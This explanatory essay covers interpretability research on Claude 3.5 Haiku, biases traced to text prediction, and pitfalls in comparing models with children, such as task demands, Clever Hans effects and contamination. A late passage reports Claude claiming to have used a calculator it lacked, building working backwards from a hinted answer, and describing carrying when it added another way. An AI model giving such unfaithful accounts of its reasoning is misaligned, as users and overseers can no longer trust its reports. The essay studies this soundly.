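As a language model processes text, each layer of its network produces a long list of numbers. Researchers can record these numbers and look for information in them. The simplest method is a probe, a small program trained to predict a property of the text from the numbers, such as whether a word is a noun.

A successful probe shows that information can be decoded from a model's internal activations, but not that the model uses it. Similarly, a fuel gauge carries information about the tank, but moving the needle by hand doesn't change how far the car can go. Kendiukhov (2025), in *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models*, adds that a powerful probe may compute the answer itself instead of reading it from the model.

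Researchers test whether a model's internal activity affects its output by changing that activity and seeing what the model then produces. In one of Kendiukhov's examples, they record the activity while the model processes a sentence about the Eiffel Tower, then copy one piece of it into the model while it processes a sentence about the Colosseum. If the model now places the Colosseum in Paris, that piece of activity helps determine the answer.

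Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used interventions of this kind on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024. A neuron in such a network usually responds to many unrelated things, so the team trained a substitute for parts of the network, made of 30 million "features" that more often correspond to one recognisable thing, such as a place or a rhyme. They then charted which features drive which others on the way to an answer. The chart describes the substitute, so it is only a hypothesis about Claude, and they tested it by turning the same features up or down in Claude itself. The companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*, describes the method.

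The researchers' introductory example is the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Claude completes with "Austin". The chart suggested that features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce the answer. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and switched on features for California, Claude answered "Sacramento". If Claude had only memorised the sentence about Dallas, this change would not be expected to produce the capital of California. The chart also showed a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, so Claude was using a shortcut alongside the two-step route.

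### A rhyme and a sum

Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude to complete a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". It wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers found that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active on the line break, before Claude had written a word of the second line. They had expected Claude to improvise, choosing a rhyme only when it reached the end of the line.

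When they suppressed "rabbit" at that point, Claude wrote a different line that ended in "habit". The same kind of change had no effect at other tokens. They also inserted "rabbit" or "green" as the planned word in 25 other poems, and in 70% of cases Claude ended the line with the inserted word. One of those poems began "There once was a bot named Claude". Claude's own second line was "Whose responses were never flawed", but with "green" inserted it wrote "who tried to be helpful and green".

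A network that produces one token at a time can choose a word several tokens ahead and write towards it. The researchers found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Claude may not plan in the other half, or their tools may have failed to detect the planning.

They also traced how Claude adds 36 and 59. One route used features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 to estimate that the answer was near 92. A parallel route used only the last digits, looking up that 6 and 9 give a number ending in 5. The number near 92 that ends in 5 is 95. Numbers with the same last digit are ten apart, so the estimate can be off by as much as four and the combined answer will still be right. The two routes are much like the shortcuts that left two candidates for 347 + 586, but here the estimate is close enough to the answer to pick one.

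When researchers asked Claude how it had solved an addition problem, it said it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. Schools teach this method, but the researchers found no sign that Claude had used it. They point out that a model learns to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but learns to add through whatever changes to its network reduced its errors during training. Training therefore doesn't force the model's explanation to match the method it uses.

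The feature for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9 was also active in text that contains no sums. For example, in a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, the year of publication is 36 more than 1959, the year before the journal was founded. The feature helped Claude predict 1995. When the researchers replaced it with the feature for two numbers ending in 9, Claude predicted 1998. Memorising the sentence "36 + 59 = 95" wouldn't produce that result.

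### Counting characters

The study of line breaks that Scott Alexander relied on concerns text wrapped at a fixed width, as in many documents. To predict where a line ends, a model needs the number of characters already in the line, the line width and the length of the next word. People can judge these by eye, but a model has to infer them because its input consists of tokens rather than letters on a page.

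Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, wrapped ordinary prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, Claude 3.5 Haiku was predicting the line breaks correctly with high probability at every width. In one example, the lines were 50 characters wide and the current line had reached 42, which left eight. The next word, "aluminum", needed ten with its space and full stop, so Claude started a new line.

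Inside the network, the count corresponds to a position along a curve that twists through six dimensions. The curve is a compromise between a straight line, which would have to be very long to keep 150 different counts apart, and giving each count its own dimension, which would take 150 dimensions. A second curve represents the width of the line of text. Parts of the network called attention heads rotate one curve against the other, rather like turning two dials whose marks line up when the line of text is nearly full. Several heads do this with slightly different offsets, and together they give a good estimate of the space remaining. A later stage compares this estimate with the length of the word Claude is about to write.

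Gurnee and colleagues deleted the activity in the dimensions that carry the character count. Claude's predictions got much worse when the next token was a line break, and hardly changed otherwise. They also replaced the activity for 42 characters with the activity typical of other counts, which changed whether Claude broke the line.

*The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers* (2026) follows a small transformer as it learns the same task. Early in training, deleting the count has no effect. Deleting it begins to matter as the curve forms, around when the network starts to predict line breaks accurately.

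### What the interventions leave open

An intervention best supports a claim about mechanism when it has a specific effect that the researchers predicted. Damaging almost any part of a network makes its answers worse, so a worse answer alone is weak evidence. Swapping in California and getting "Sacramento" is much stronger evidence, because few other hypotheses would predict that answer.

Even so, Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge limits to their evidence. Their method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their published examples from these successes. Even in those examples, they captured only a small fraction of what was going on. The method doesn't explain why attention heads attend to some tokens more than others. Some interventions also needed unnaturally strong changes, which may make the network behave in ways it normally wouldn't.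 For instance, to make Claude give a synonym instead of an antonym, they had to set the synonym features to six times their normal level.

The researchers rightly describe their examples as existence proofs. The examples show that one model planned some rhymes and added some numbers by parallel routes, but not that every model does this or that Claude always does. Failing to find a mechanism is even weaker evidence, because the tools miss so much. The researchers also work for the company that makes the model, although outside groups have used similar methods to study related mechanisms in other networks.

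### The marks that training leaves

The tracing studies found general methods in a network trained to predict text. Other researchers have started from the training and asked where it should cause errors. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) reasoned that a system trained to predict probable text would do worse when the correct answer is improbable text, even on tasks where probability should not matter.

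Their best-known test uses a shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. With a shift of 13, "stork" becomes "fgbex". Anyone who follows the rule can decode a strange message as easily as an ordinary one. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a probable sequence of words, but only 13% when it was an improbable one.

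Bayes' rule shows how this can happen. If c is the coded text and m a possible message, then

P(m | c) ∝ P(c | m) × P(m).

The first factor on the right measures how well the message fits the code, and the second how probable the message is as a piece of text. For someone who decodes perfectly, the first factor is zero for every message but the right one, so the second makes no difference. For a system that decodes unreliably, it can decide the answer. Suppose the message is "put the kettle on the stork", and the system's shaky decoding favours "stork" over "stove" by 50 to 1. If "stove" is a thousand times more probable at the end of that sentence, the system will favour "stove" by 20 to 1. (These numbers are invented.)

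Later studies by overlapping groups tested models that write out their steps. *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy, 2024) tested GPT-4. McCoy's group then tested o1, OpenAI's first model trained specifically for reasoning.

| Model and test | Improbable answers | Probable answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, 2023 | 13% | 51% |
| GPT-4 with written steps, 2024 | 26% | 70% |
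| o1, 2024 | 47% | 92% |

The tests differed, so the rows aren't strictly comparable, but the gap appears in each. In the o1 study, the model also wrote fewer reasoning tokens when the answer was probable. All of these models are now old, so the percentages don't show how a current one would score. A model that can run programs could avoid the problem by writing a few lines of code to do the decoding.

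GPT-4 was doing some real decoding, because even 13% accuracy on improbable sequences of words is too high to come from chance. But its ability was unreliable, and its expectations about text helped in some cases and hurt in others. People make this kind of error too, for example when proofreading their own writing.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) looked for a different mark of training in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* They trained a transformer on simulated planetary orbits until it predicted the planets' next positions accurately. Then they gave it a little further training on a new task, predicting the force on a planet. By Newton's law that force is

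F = G m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the two bodies, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. If the network had organised its predictions around this law, it should have picked up the new task easily. Instead, when the researchers searched for a formula that matched its answers, they got one that looked nothing like Newton's, and they got different formulas for different sets of solar systems. They concluded that the network had learned rules of thumb that worked for its original task.

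The orbit model could fairly have been compared to Kepler, who described the orbits accurately decades before Newton without knowing the law of gravitation. A network can predict where a planet will be next without representing force, so training didn't have to produce that representation. Predicting a line break, in contrast, is very hard without some estimate of the number of characters, and Claude did learn to count them. A network seems more likely to acquire knowledge if its predictions are worse without it, which is a reason not to assume that good prediction always brings deep understanding. The orbit model was also a small network trained only on orbits. A language model is trained on physics textbooks and can state Newton's law, but we would have to test whether it applies the law to a new problem.

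### Three ways to add

In *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) think a model's strategy should be judged by whether it is robust and works on new cases. They use the term "mechanistic chauvinism" for the mistake of concluding that a model's solution isn't general only because its strategy differs from people's, even when it does as well as they do or better. They use addition as their example, and three imaginary adders illustrate the point.

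The first system adds as children learn to at school, from right to left with carrying. The second finds the remainders that each number leaves when divided by 7, 11 and 13, then adds the remainders for each divisor, without ever carrying. For 347 + 586, the remainders of the sum are 2, 9 and 10, and 933 is the only number from 0 to 1,000 that leaves all three. For larger numbers it uses more divisors. The third has memorised the answers to all 810,000 sums of two three-digit numbers, but its table can't help with anything else.

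| | Carries | Uses remainders | Has memorised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-digit sums | Correct | Correct, with enough divisors | Correct |
| Ten-digit sums | Correct | Correct, with more divisors | No answer |
| A typical slip on 347 + 586 | 923, from a forgotten carry | 647, from one remainder that is off by 1 | Whatever is in the wrong entry |
| Switching to base 8 | Carry at 8 instead of 10 | Read and write numerals differently | Learn 200,704 new sums |

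Suppose three systems get full marks on a test of three-digit sums. One carries digits as people do, one uses remainders, and one has memorised a table of answers. A chauvinist, who accepts only human methods, would accept only the first. That would be a mistake about the second, which can add numbers of any length. The chauvinist is right to reject the third, but not because its method differs from ours. It can't add numbers outside its table, and this would still be a limitation if people added that way too.

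What matters is how much a system can do with what it has memorised, not whether it has memorised anything. A child who carries has memorised the sums of single digits, and so, in effect, has Claude. With those hundred sums and a rule for carrying, the child can add any two whole numbers, whereas 810,000 memorised sums without a rule would answer only those 810,000 problems. Claude's parallel routes are closer to the child's method, but Lindsey and colleagues traced them on numbers below 100, so their charts don't show how well Claude adds ten-digit numbers.

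Real networks can also contain more than one method of adding. Millière and Rathkopf describe small transformers that learned addition on a clock face, where 9 + 5 makes 2. The networks formed a general method while memorised answers were still interfering with it. They did well on new sums only after further training removed the memorised answers. Halfway through training, the question of whether such a network "really adds" or "just memorises" would have had no single answer.

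Millière and Rathkopf consider the objection that we should measure models against human thought because it is the only clear example we have. They agree that researchers have to start there, but they treat human abilities as a guide to what to look for rather than a list of requirements. This seems right for deciding whether a model has an ability. Differences in method still matter, though, because two systems that can both add numbers in general will make different mistakes if they use different methods.

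### What a system's method lets us predict

Method matters most when a system meets something unfamiliar. On familiar material, a good score is usually enough to go on. On unfamiliar material, we need a reason to think the method will still work, and the mechanism sometimes provides one. The attention heads that Gurnee and colleagues studied compare the count with whatever width the document has, so we would expect them to work at a width nobody had tried. They also work when something other than a line break separates the lines. But we would expect a model that decodes ciphers partly by guessing probable text to do worse on messages full of names, codes or odd vocabulary.

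The method also affects which errors we miss. If a person muddles a few letters in a cipher, the result is often nonsense and easy to notice. A system that relies on probability tends to replace a strange but correct word with an ordinary wrong one, so the sentence still reads smoothly. Anyone checking its work should compare the surprising parts with the original, because fluency doesn't show that the result is right.

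How a system reaches its answers also affects how easily it learns a new task. The adder that carries needs only one new rule for base 8, while the memoriser has to start again. The orbit model came closer to starting again when its task changed from positions to forces. Claude uses the same addition features for sums, citations and tables of measurements, so training that improved them in one setting might well improve its performance in the others, although the tracing study didn't test this.

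Finally, how a model reaches its answers matters when we are deciding whether to believe its account of what it did. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude a problem that required the cosine of 23,423, which it couldn't work out directly. In one version, it claimed to have used a calculator, though it had none, and the researchers found no sign of a real calculation. In another, the prompt said that someone had worked out the problem by hand and got 4. Claude worked backwards from 4 and reported a cosine of 0.8, because its next step was to multiply the cosine by 5. When the researchers suggested other answers, it produced working that led to those instead. On an easier problem, which required the square root of 64, it got 8 whatever they suggested.

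The written steps looked equally reasonable in each case, so reading them wouldn't have shown which ones Claude had followed. Changing the hint did, and that requires no access to the network. We can also check a model's errors from outside. Someone who sometimes forgets to carry when adding gets answers that are too low. A system that combines a rough estimate with the correct last digit will sometimes be ten too low and sometimes ten too high. If a model's explanation describes carrying but its answers are often ten too high, we have a reason to doubt the explanation.

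## Why can the same test measure different things in a child and in a model?

A test score depends on the ability researchers want to measure and on everything else the test requires, such as understanding the question. Those other requirements can be easy for a child and hard for a model, or the other way round. Child psychologists encountered this problem decades before anyone tested a language model, because young children often fail a test for reasons that have little to do with the ability being tested.

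### Counters and a naughty teddy

The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget wanted to know when children grasp that moving things around doesn't change how many there are, which he called conservation of number. Gelman's *Cognitive Development* (1978) describes the usual procedure. The experimenter lays out ten red checkers and ten blue ones in two matching rows and asks whether the rows have the same number. Five-year-olds and eight-year-olds usually say yes. The experimenter then rearranges one row and asks again. Eight-year-olds still say the numbers are equal, but younger children tend to say the longer row has more. According to Simply Psychology's *Conservation (Piaget)*, Piaget's explanation was that younger children fix on one feature, here the length of the row, and can't reverse the change in their minds.

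In 1974 James McGarrigle and Margaret Donaldson suggested that children's answers were partly a response to the experimenter's behavior. When an adult deliberately moves the counters and then asks the same question again, a child may take this as a hint that the answer has changed. So McGarrigle and Donaldson had a "naughty teddy" disturb the row, as if by accident, and kept the rest of the task the same.

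JoVE, a publisher of filmed experiments, describes a modern demonstration with two groups of children. With one group, the researcher says "Now, watch me" and pushes the counters in one row together until they touch. With the other, she acts surprised, warns that the naughty bear is going to spoil the game, and uses the bear to move the counters. JoVE explains that the bear draws attention away from the researcher, so the children are less likely to wonder what she wants.

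McGarrigle and Donaldson tested 80 children in Edinburgh, according to Save My Exams' *Development of Conservation (AQA GCSE Psychology)*. The children were more likely to say that the rows were still equal when the teddy had moved the counters. *Pragmatics in the False-Belief Task* cites the result as an example of how changing the context can improve children's answers when the task's structure stays the same.

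Moore objected in 1986 that the teddy might distract children. A distracted child could say "the same" again without noticing that anything had moved, and would then get credit for an understanding she hadn't used. An experimenter could check this by letting the teddy steal a counter, because a child who is paying attention should then say that one row has fewer. Samuel and Bryant found in 1984, without using a teddy, that younger children do better if the experimenter asks the question only once. Distraction can't explain that result, so Piaget's procedure probably did make some children look less capable than they were. These findings show that the age at which children seem to acquire conservation depends partly on how an adult asks, not that all young children understand it.

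A language model needs a different kind of help. In *BabyReasoningBench*, Dhole (2026) gave a written version of the accidental task to two small models trained on speech to children. The model trained on 10 million words got all 11 questions right, while the one trained on 100 million got 6. Extra text is unlikely to have made a model worse at understanding number, so the scores probably depend on something else, such as the wording of the answers. Dhole took the answer with the highest total log-probability as the model's choice. Each extra token lowers that total, which favours short answers, so Dhole tried to keep the answers similar in length. A written version also describes what the bear did, while a child has to see it and remember it. Dhole considers most such tasks trivial for the leading models when presented as text.

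### One pair of sentences, two ways of asking

Psychologists use the term "auxiliary task demand" for something a test requires besides the ability it is meant to measure, such as guessing what the experimenter wants. Turning the sums in an arithmetic test into stories adds a demand of this kind, reading, while using larger numbers only makes the arithmetic harder. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, distinguish these demands from ordinary difficulty and ask whether they hide abilities in models as they do in children.

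One of their tests was about grammar. There are two ways to find out whether a model distinguishes "Rachelle had bought that chair" from "Rachelle had bought that chairs".

1. Calculate the probability that the model gives to each whole sentence. It passes if the grammatical sentence is more probable.
2. Show it both sentences, ask which is more grammatically correct, and tell it to respond with 1 or 2. It passes if it gives the right digit a higher probability than the wrong one.

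The network is the same in both cases, and so is whatever it has learned about "that" and "chairs". But in the second case it also has to treat the text as a question, compare two sentences, keep track of their order and answer with a digit. The researchers asked each question twice, once with the sentences in each order, so a model that always favoured "1" would score 50%.

They tested word prediction in a similar way. One passage describes a breakfast outdoors and ends "It almost made up for the lack of", and the missing word is "coffee". The direct method measures the probability the model gives "coffee" after that text. The other method first asks the model what word is most likely to come next, then measures the same probability. Pretraining consists of predicting the next token, yet the models generally gave the right word a lower probability when they were asked for a prediction.

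In two further tests, one using digit puzzles and the other trick questions, the researchers compared how models did when choosing between given answers and when writing their own. They treat writing an answer as more demanding. In all, they tested 13 models from five families, ranging from 1 billion to 70 billion adjustable numbers.

Hu and Frank measured most of the gaps between formats in log odds, where a model that gets a proportion P of the items right has log odds of

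ln(P / (1 − P)).

A fall from 80% to 55% is a gap of about 1.2, and a fall from 90% to 80% is a gap of about 0.8. This scale is convenient because the formula that links a child's ability θ and an item's difficulty δ to the chance of a right answer makes the log odds exactly θ − δ. If the harder format merely added a fixed amount d to the difficulty, the gap would be

(θ − δ) − (θ − δ − d) = d

for weak and strong models alike. Hu and Frank found instead that the gap tended to be larger in smaller models. For word prediction they measured it as a difference in log-probability, with the same result. The relationship between size and format was statistically significant for word prediction (p = 0.005), the digit puzzles (p = 0.009) and, only just, grammar (p = 0.046), but not for the trick questions. One family, called Pythia, mostly didn't show the pattern. The researchers also tested a single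 model at ten points in its training, on word prediction and the digit puzzles, and the less demanding format revealed each ability earlier.

Guessing may explain part of the gap in the digit puzzles. A model that can't solve a puzzle will sometimes pick the right answer from a list by chance, but will hardly ever write the right answer itself, which inflates the gap for the weakest models. Grammar and word prediction are better evidence, because guessing scores 50% in both grammar formats and the word test measures probabilities instead of counting right answers.

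The trick questions show that a less demanding format can also give a model too much credit. In one, a chair and a coat together cost $13, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The coat costs $1.50, but the tempting answer is $3. The larger models strongly preferred the tempting kind of answer. The smallest slightly preferred the correct kind, but they preferred other, atypical answers to both. When researchers compare only the correct and the tempting answer, a small model can therefore get credit for preferring the correct one, even though it would have given neither.

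Hu and Frank suggest that small models lose more when the format is harder because a larger network has more capacity to interpret the question and to hold on to a result while it processes the rest of the prompt. Their experiments show the pattern but don't establish the cause. Hu and Frank compare this pattern to the way that demands on memory, attention or self-control affect younger children more than older ones. Babies of six to nine months, for example, look towards an object that someone names, well before they can say the name themselves. But Hu and Frank do not match models with ages, and they say that a small model is not a model of a young child, nor a large one a model of an adult.

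All 13 models also had no training beyond pretraining. A chatbot of the same size has been trained extensively to reply in formats like a 1 or a 2, so its score might well drop less when it has to answer that way. The experiment is most relevant to people who test small or untuned models and conclude from a failed prompt that the models lack the knowledge.

### When only the people got practice

A test that compares probabilities can still be unfair. *Can Transformers Process Recursive Nested Constructions, Like Humans?* (Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues, 2022) used this method, but its comparison was lopsided.

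The researchers tested sentences that contain one clause inside another, such as "The keys that the man near the cabinet holds are red". A reader has to match "are" with "keys" and "holds" with "man". At each verb, the researchers compared the probability of the correct form with that of the wrong one. When the inner clause was short ("that the man holds"), the transformers were close to perfect. When it was three words longer, as with "near the cabinet", performance on the inner verb fell sharply in some conditions. The four versions of GPT-2 did worst when a singular noun stood between two plural ones, as in "The keys that the man near the cabinets". There they gave a higher probability to the equivalent of "hold" more than half the time. That is worse than chance, so something in the sentence, presumably the plural nouns, was pulling them towards the wrong form.

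In an earlier experiment, people also found the inner verb difficult but stayed above chance. Lakretz and colleagues concluded that the transformers' grasp of syntax was brittle compared with people's.

Andrew Lampinen reexamined the comparison in 2023. Millière and Rathkopf report that the people in the study had received substantial instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received no such preparation. Lampinen gave language models a prompt with a few examples to match the people's preparation. The models then did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than people had seen.

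Testing the claim that people are better than the models requires preparing both equally. The examples may have taught the models something instead of revealing what they already knew, but the same could be true of the people's training. It also seems unlikely that a network with no grasp of English agreement could learn it from a few sentences in a prompt.

### Right answers without the ability

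Test-takers can also succeed without having the ability a test is meant to measure. The standard example is Clever Hans, a horse that became famous in Germany in 1904 for doing arithmetic, telling the time and naming the composer of a piece of music, always by tapping a hoof. Many people suspected that his trainer was signalling to him, but Hans could perform with the trainer away, and an official study that year concluded that his abilities were genuine.

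The psychologist Oskar Pfungst solved the puzzle in 1907 by changing what the questioner knew and what the horse could see. Hans failed when the questioner didn't know the answer or when Hans couldn't see the questioner's face. He had learned to stop tapping when the questioner's expression changed slightly. Questioners made these changes without meaning to, and Pfungst couldn't suppress his own even when he tried.

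The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell retells the story in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, an essay based on her talk at the machine learning conference NeurIPS 2025. She argues that people who test AI systems seldom run controls like Pfungst's, even though the systems can get right answers in several ways that the test designers didn't intend.

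One reason is contamination, in which test items end up in a model's training data. If a model has memorised the answers to 40% of the items and can solve half of the rest, it scores 70%, but it would score 50% on new items. Very few young children have read about Piaget's experiments, whereas a model's training text may well include textbooks and revision notes that describe them along with the right answers. Searching the training data for exact copies won't catch every case, because a model can work out an answer from several similar items it has seen, which the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati calls approximate retrieval.

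Contamination is less of a problem when researchers compare a model's scores on the same items in two formats. A leaked item could raise both scores, but there is no strong reason to expect it to raise one more than the other. Hu and Frank rely on this for their own tests, some of which were on the internet before developers trained the models.

To find out whether a model has only learned familiar items, researchers can alter the items in ways that shouldn't matter. Mitchell and Martha Lewis did this with letter puzzles. If abc changes to abd, what should pqrs change to? The usual answer is pqrt, since the last letter moves on by one. They then set the same kind of puzzle in made-up alphabets, some with a few letters out of order and others with symbols in place of letters. People did about as well as before, but the GPT models did substantially worse.

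Mitchell's group also looked at puzzles that models got right. François Chollet designed a set called ARC, in which the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. Chollet wanted the puzzles to depend only on basic concepts, such as objects, small numbers and simple shapes. A pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 scored 87.5% on 100 of them.

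The group gave o3, Claude and Gemini easier puzzles of the same type, known as ConceptARC, each built around one concept, such as "inside and outside". They asked for the rule in words as well as the finished grid. When people got the grid right, they stated the intended rule about 90% of the time, compared with about 70% for the models. In the other 30%, the model's rule either didn't fit the examples or fitted them without using the puzzle's concept.

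People and models didn't really receive the same puzzle. People see colours, but the models do much better if researchers replace each colour with an arbitrary number, such as 8 for light blue. In a puzzle about horizontal and vertical shapes, Gemini came up with a rule about the numbers' arithmetical properties, which nobody looking at the colours could have done. In the same puzzle, o3 produced the correct grid from a rule that ignored orientation and didn't fit the examples.

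The rule a model states may not be the one it followed. Claude, for example, described carrying the 1 when it had added in another way. Mitchell replies that the models' rules almost always matched the grids they produced, including the wrong ones. This is decent evidence that the models followed those rules, though a description made up afterwards could match too. The 70% may also not apply to current models, since the three tested are no longer new.

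The researchers also tried the coloured pictures, and the models did badly. In some cases the models stated the intended rule but failed to carry it out, for example because they misjudged the size of the grid. A score based on finished grids would therefore give the models too much credit when the puzzles come as numbers and too little when they come as pictures.

### The child's score can be wrong too

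A comparison also depends on what children can do, and psychologists sometimes disagree about that. LaMDA's perfect score for choosing the helper counted as a match with children only because an experiment had found that infants choose the helper, and that finding now looks doubtful.

In the original 2007 study, babies as young as six months watched a wooden circle with googly eyes try to climb a hill and slide back. In one scene a triangle pushed it to the top, and in the other a square pushed it down. Almost all the babies then reached for the helper. The researchers also ran versions that tested some simpler explanations, such as a liking for upward movement, and the babies showed no clear preference in those.

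In 2012, Damian Scarf and his colleagues noticed another difference between the scenes, which was that the climber bounced up and down when it reached the top with the triangle's help but never bounced in the other scene. Perhaps the babies just enjoyed the bouncing. Scarf's group rebuilt the hill and varied where the climber bounced.

| Where the climber bounced | Prediction if babies like helpers | Prediction if babies like bouncing | What babies chose |
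|---|---|---|---|
| At the top, after help | Helper | Helper | Helper |
| At the bottom, after hindrance | Helper | Hinderer | Hinderer |
| In both scenes | Helper | No preference | No preference |

Only the second and third rows can separate the two explanations, and the original study used the first. Kiley Hamlin, its first author, responded in 2015 with further experiments and argued that subtle changes in the new scenes might have stopped babies from seeing that the climber wanted to reach the top. In 2024, researchers in 37 laboratories repeated the original study with many more babies and found no significant difference between how often the babies chose the helper and the hinderer.

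A study that large should have detected an effect anywhere near as strong as the one reported in 2007, though another method might still reveal that babies prefer helpfulness. If babies don't have that preference, LaMDA's choice matched what an adult would say about the story rather than what a baby would do.

### Six principles

Mitchell proposes six principles for testing machines, drawn mostly from research on babies and animals. Each would help with some of these errors.

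| Principle | Errors it helps to catch |
|---|---|
| Be aware of your own tendency to see human qualities in babies, animals and machines | Judging a chatbot's abilities by how much it talks like a child |
| Doubt every hypothesis, including your own, and run control experiments | Crediting Clever Hans with arithmetic; overlooking the bouncing climber |
| Vary the test items | Mistaking contamination or approximate retrieval for a general ability |
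| Be curious about how the system gets its answers | Counting a correct grid as proof of the intended concept |
| Consider performance versus competence | Concluding from a failed prompt that a model doesn't know grammar, or from a failed question that a child can't conserve number |
| Analyse the errors and take negative results seriously | Missing the pattern in GPT-2's wrong verbs; ignoring the 37 laboratories |

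She calls the second perhaps the most important and thinks AI research largely ignores it. It is also the hardest to follow, because no procedure reliably leads to the right alternative explanation. The 2007 study had control experiments, but none that controlled for bouncing.

None of the six says outright that people and models need the same preparation. Someone could follow all six while studying the transformers in the agreement test and never learn that the people were given practice. Millière and Rathkopf make this a separate requirement. They say a comparison is meaningful only if people and models face similar auxiliary demands, including similar instructions, examples and motivation.

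### Can "competence" excuse any failure?

If researchers can use the distinction between competence and performance to blame every failure on the test, no result could show that a model lacks an ability. Someone who believes that a model can reason could blame each wrong answer on the prompt, then the format, then the numbers.

To prevent this, an excuse should count only if the demand it blames is what Millière and Rathkopf call genuine and auxiliary. A demand is genuine if it makes performance worse, and auxiliary if it is conceptually independent of the ability in question. In the grammar test, asking for a verdict of 1 or 2 meets both conditions. Models generally did worse when they had to give a verdict, and a speaker can follow the grammar of a language without ever judging sentences. By contrast, if a model adds in columns and gets long sums wrong, forgetting to carry is no excuse,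 because carrying is part of adding that way.

The first condition also means that someone has to remove the demand and run the test again. McGarrigle and Donaldson did this by bringing in the teddy, and Lampinen did it by adding examples. Researchers have done the same for Piaget's claim that babies under about nine months don't know that a hidden object still exists, which he based on their failure to search for a toy under a cloth. Later psychologists suggested that babies might forget the toy or be unable to coordinate the movements. If so, babies should do better on a test with no reaching, and studies that measure how long they look at hidden-object scenes have supported this prediction.

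How much a failure should count depends on how demanding the test was. Suppose we think it equally likely that a model has an ability or lacks it, and that a model without it always fails. If a model with the ability would still fail 60% of the time because of the format, then after one failure the probability that it has the ability is

0.6 / (0.6 + 1) = 37.5%,

down from 50%. If it would fail only 5% of the time, the probability drops to about 5%. Each time researchers remove a suspected demand and the model still fails, they move from the first situation towards the second. Someone who keeps making excuses has to find new ones while the evidence against the ability builds up.

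The ongoing dispute about the letter puzzles is an example. Mitchell and Lewis took the drop in scores with altered alphabets as evidence that the models lack a general ability to reason by analogy. Taylor Webb and his colleagues, who had reported the original high scores, replied that an unfamiliar alphabet forces the solver to count letter positions, which language models do badly unless they can run a program. Millière and Rathkopf point out that people also have to keep track of positions, but they can look back at the printed alphabet, so this may not hinder them.

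Webb attributes the model's failure to counting, and researchers can test this by removing the need to count. They could let the model use a program to count, or tell it which letter follows which. For example, if m comes straight after s in the new alphabet, the prompt can include that fact, and the model then only has to see that pqrs should become pqrm. If its score recovers, counting was the problem. If it still fails, Lewis and Mitchell's conclusion is much harder to reject.

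Sometimes a model fails a test because it is allowed too little computation. Jonas Geiping and his colleagues built an experimental model in 2025 that can run the same layers repeatedly before it answers. Millière and Rathkopf describe how it filled the blank in a sentence about someone who puts glow sticks in jars and has to get larger jars because the ___ were too big. After a few repetitions the model favoured "jars", but after more it favoured the correct answer, "glow sticks". The sentence and the trained network were the same throughout, so the early wrong answer was poor evidence that the model couldn't solve the problem.

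Whether a limit on computation excuses a failure depends on the ability in question. A pupil who needs pen and paper to work out 23 × 47 can multiply, but she should still fail a test of mental arithmetic.

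## Did language models reach a six-year-old's understanding of other minds?

Early in 2023, Kosinski, a psychologist at Stanford University, announced that language models could pass a test of whether children understand what other people believe. Psychologists call the ability to work out what others believe, know or want "theory of mind". In *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models*, Kosinski (2023) reported that a version of GPT-3 from January 2022 did as well as six-year-olds. The newest model in the study, a version of GPT-3.5 known as davinci-003, did as well as nine-year-olds, according to Discover Magazine's *AI Chatbot Spontaneously Develops A Theory of Mind*. Kosinski then changed the test, and in the final version of the study the same model scored below the average three-year-old.

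### A cat, a basket and a box

The test is the false-belief task, which Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner introduced in 1983. One of Kosinski's stories follows their design. John puts a cat in a basket, closes the basket and goes to school. While he is away, Mark takes the cat out, puts it in a box, closes the box and goes to work. John comes home and wants to play with the cat. Where will he look for it?

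John will look in the basket, because he didn't see Mark move the cat to the box. The child hearing the story knows the cat is in the box, so to answer correctly she has to set aside what she knows and go by what John believes.

In 2001 Henry Wellman, David Cross and Julanne Watson combined the results of 178 studies of such tasks and found that children typically go from mostly wrong to mostly right between the ages of three and five. Younger children tend to say that John will look where the cat really is, so they are right less often than if they guessed, which would make them right about half the time.

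A second kind of false-belief task uses a container with something unexpected in it. In Kosinski's version, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate". She has never seen the bag before and doesn't look inside, but she reads the label, so she should believe that it contains chocolate.

### Sixteen right answers for one point

Models were probably trained on the classic versions of these stories, so Kosinski had a research assistant who didn't know his hypothesis write 40 new tasks, 20 of each kind. He presented each story as text for the model to continue. For example, to test whether the model could predict what Sam believes, he added a sentence in which she phones a friend about her find, cut it off just before it named the contents of the bag, and recorded the model's next word.

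In the first version of the study, a model could pass simply by always attributing a false belief to the main character, or by repeating the label. After reviewers objected, Kosinski added to each task three control stories in which the character has a true belief.

| Story | What is in the bag | What Sam should believe |
|---|---|---|
| The label says "chocolate" and Sam doesn't look inside | Popcorn | Chocolate |
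| Sam looks inside before she reads the label | Popcorn | Popcorn |
| The label says "popcorn" | Popcorn | Popcorn |
| Sam's cousin tells her what is in the bag, and she believes it | Popcorn | Popcorn |

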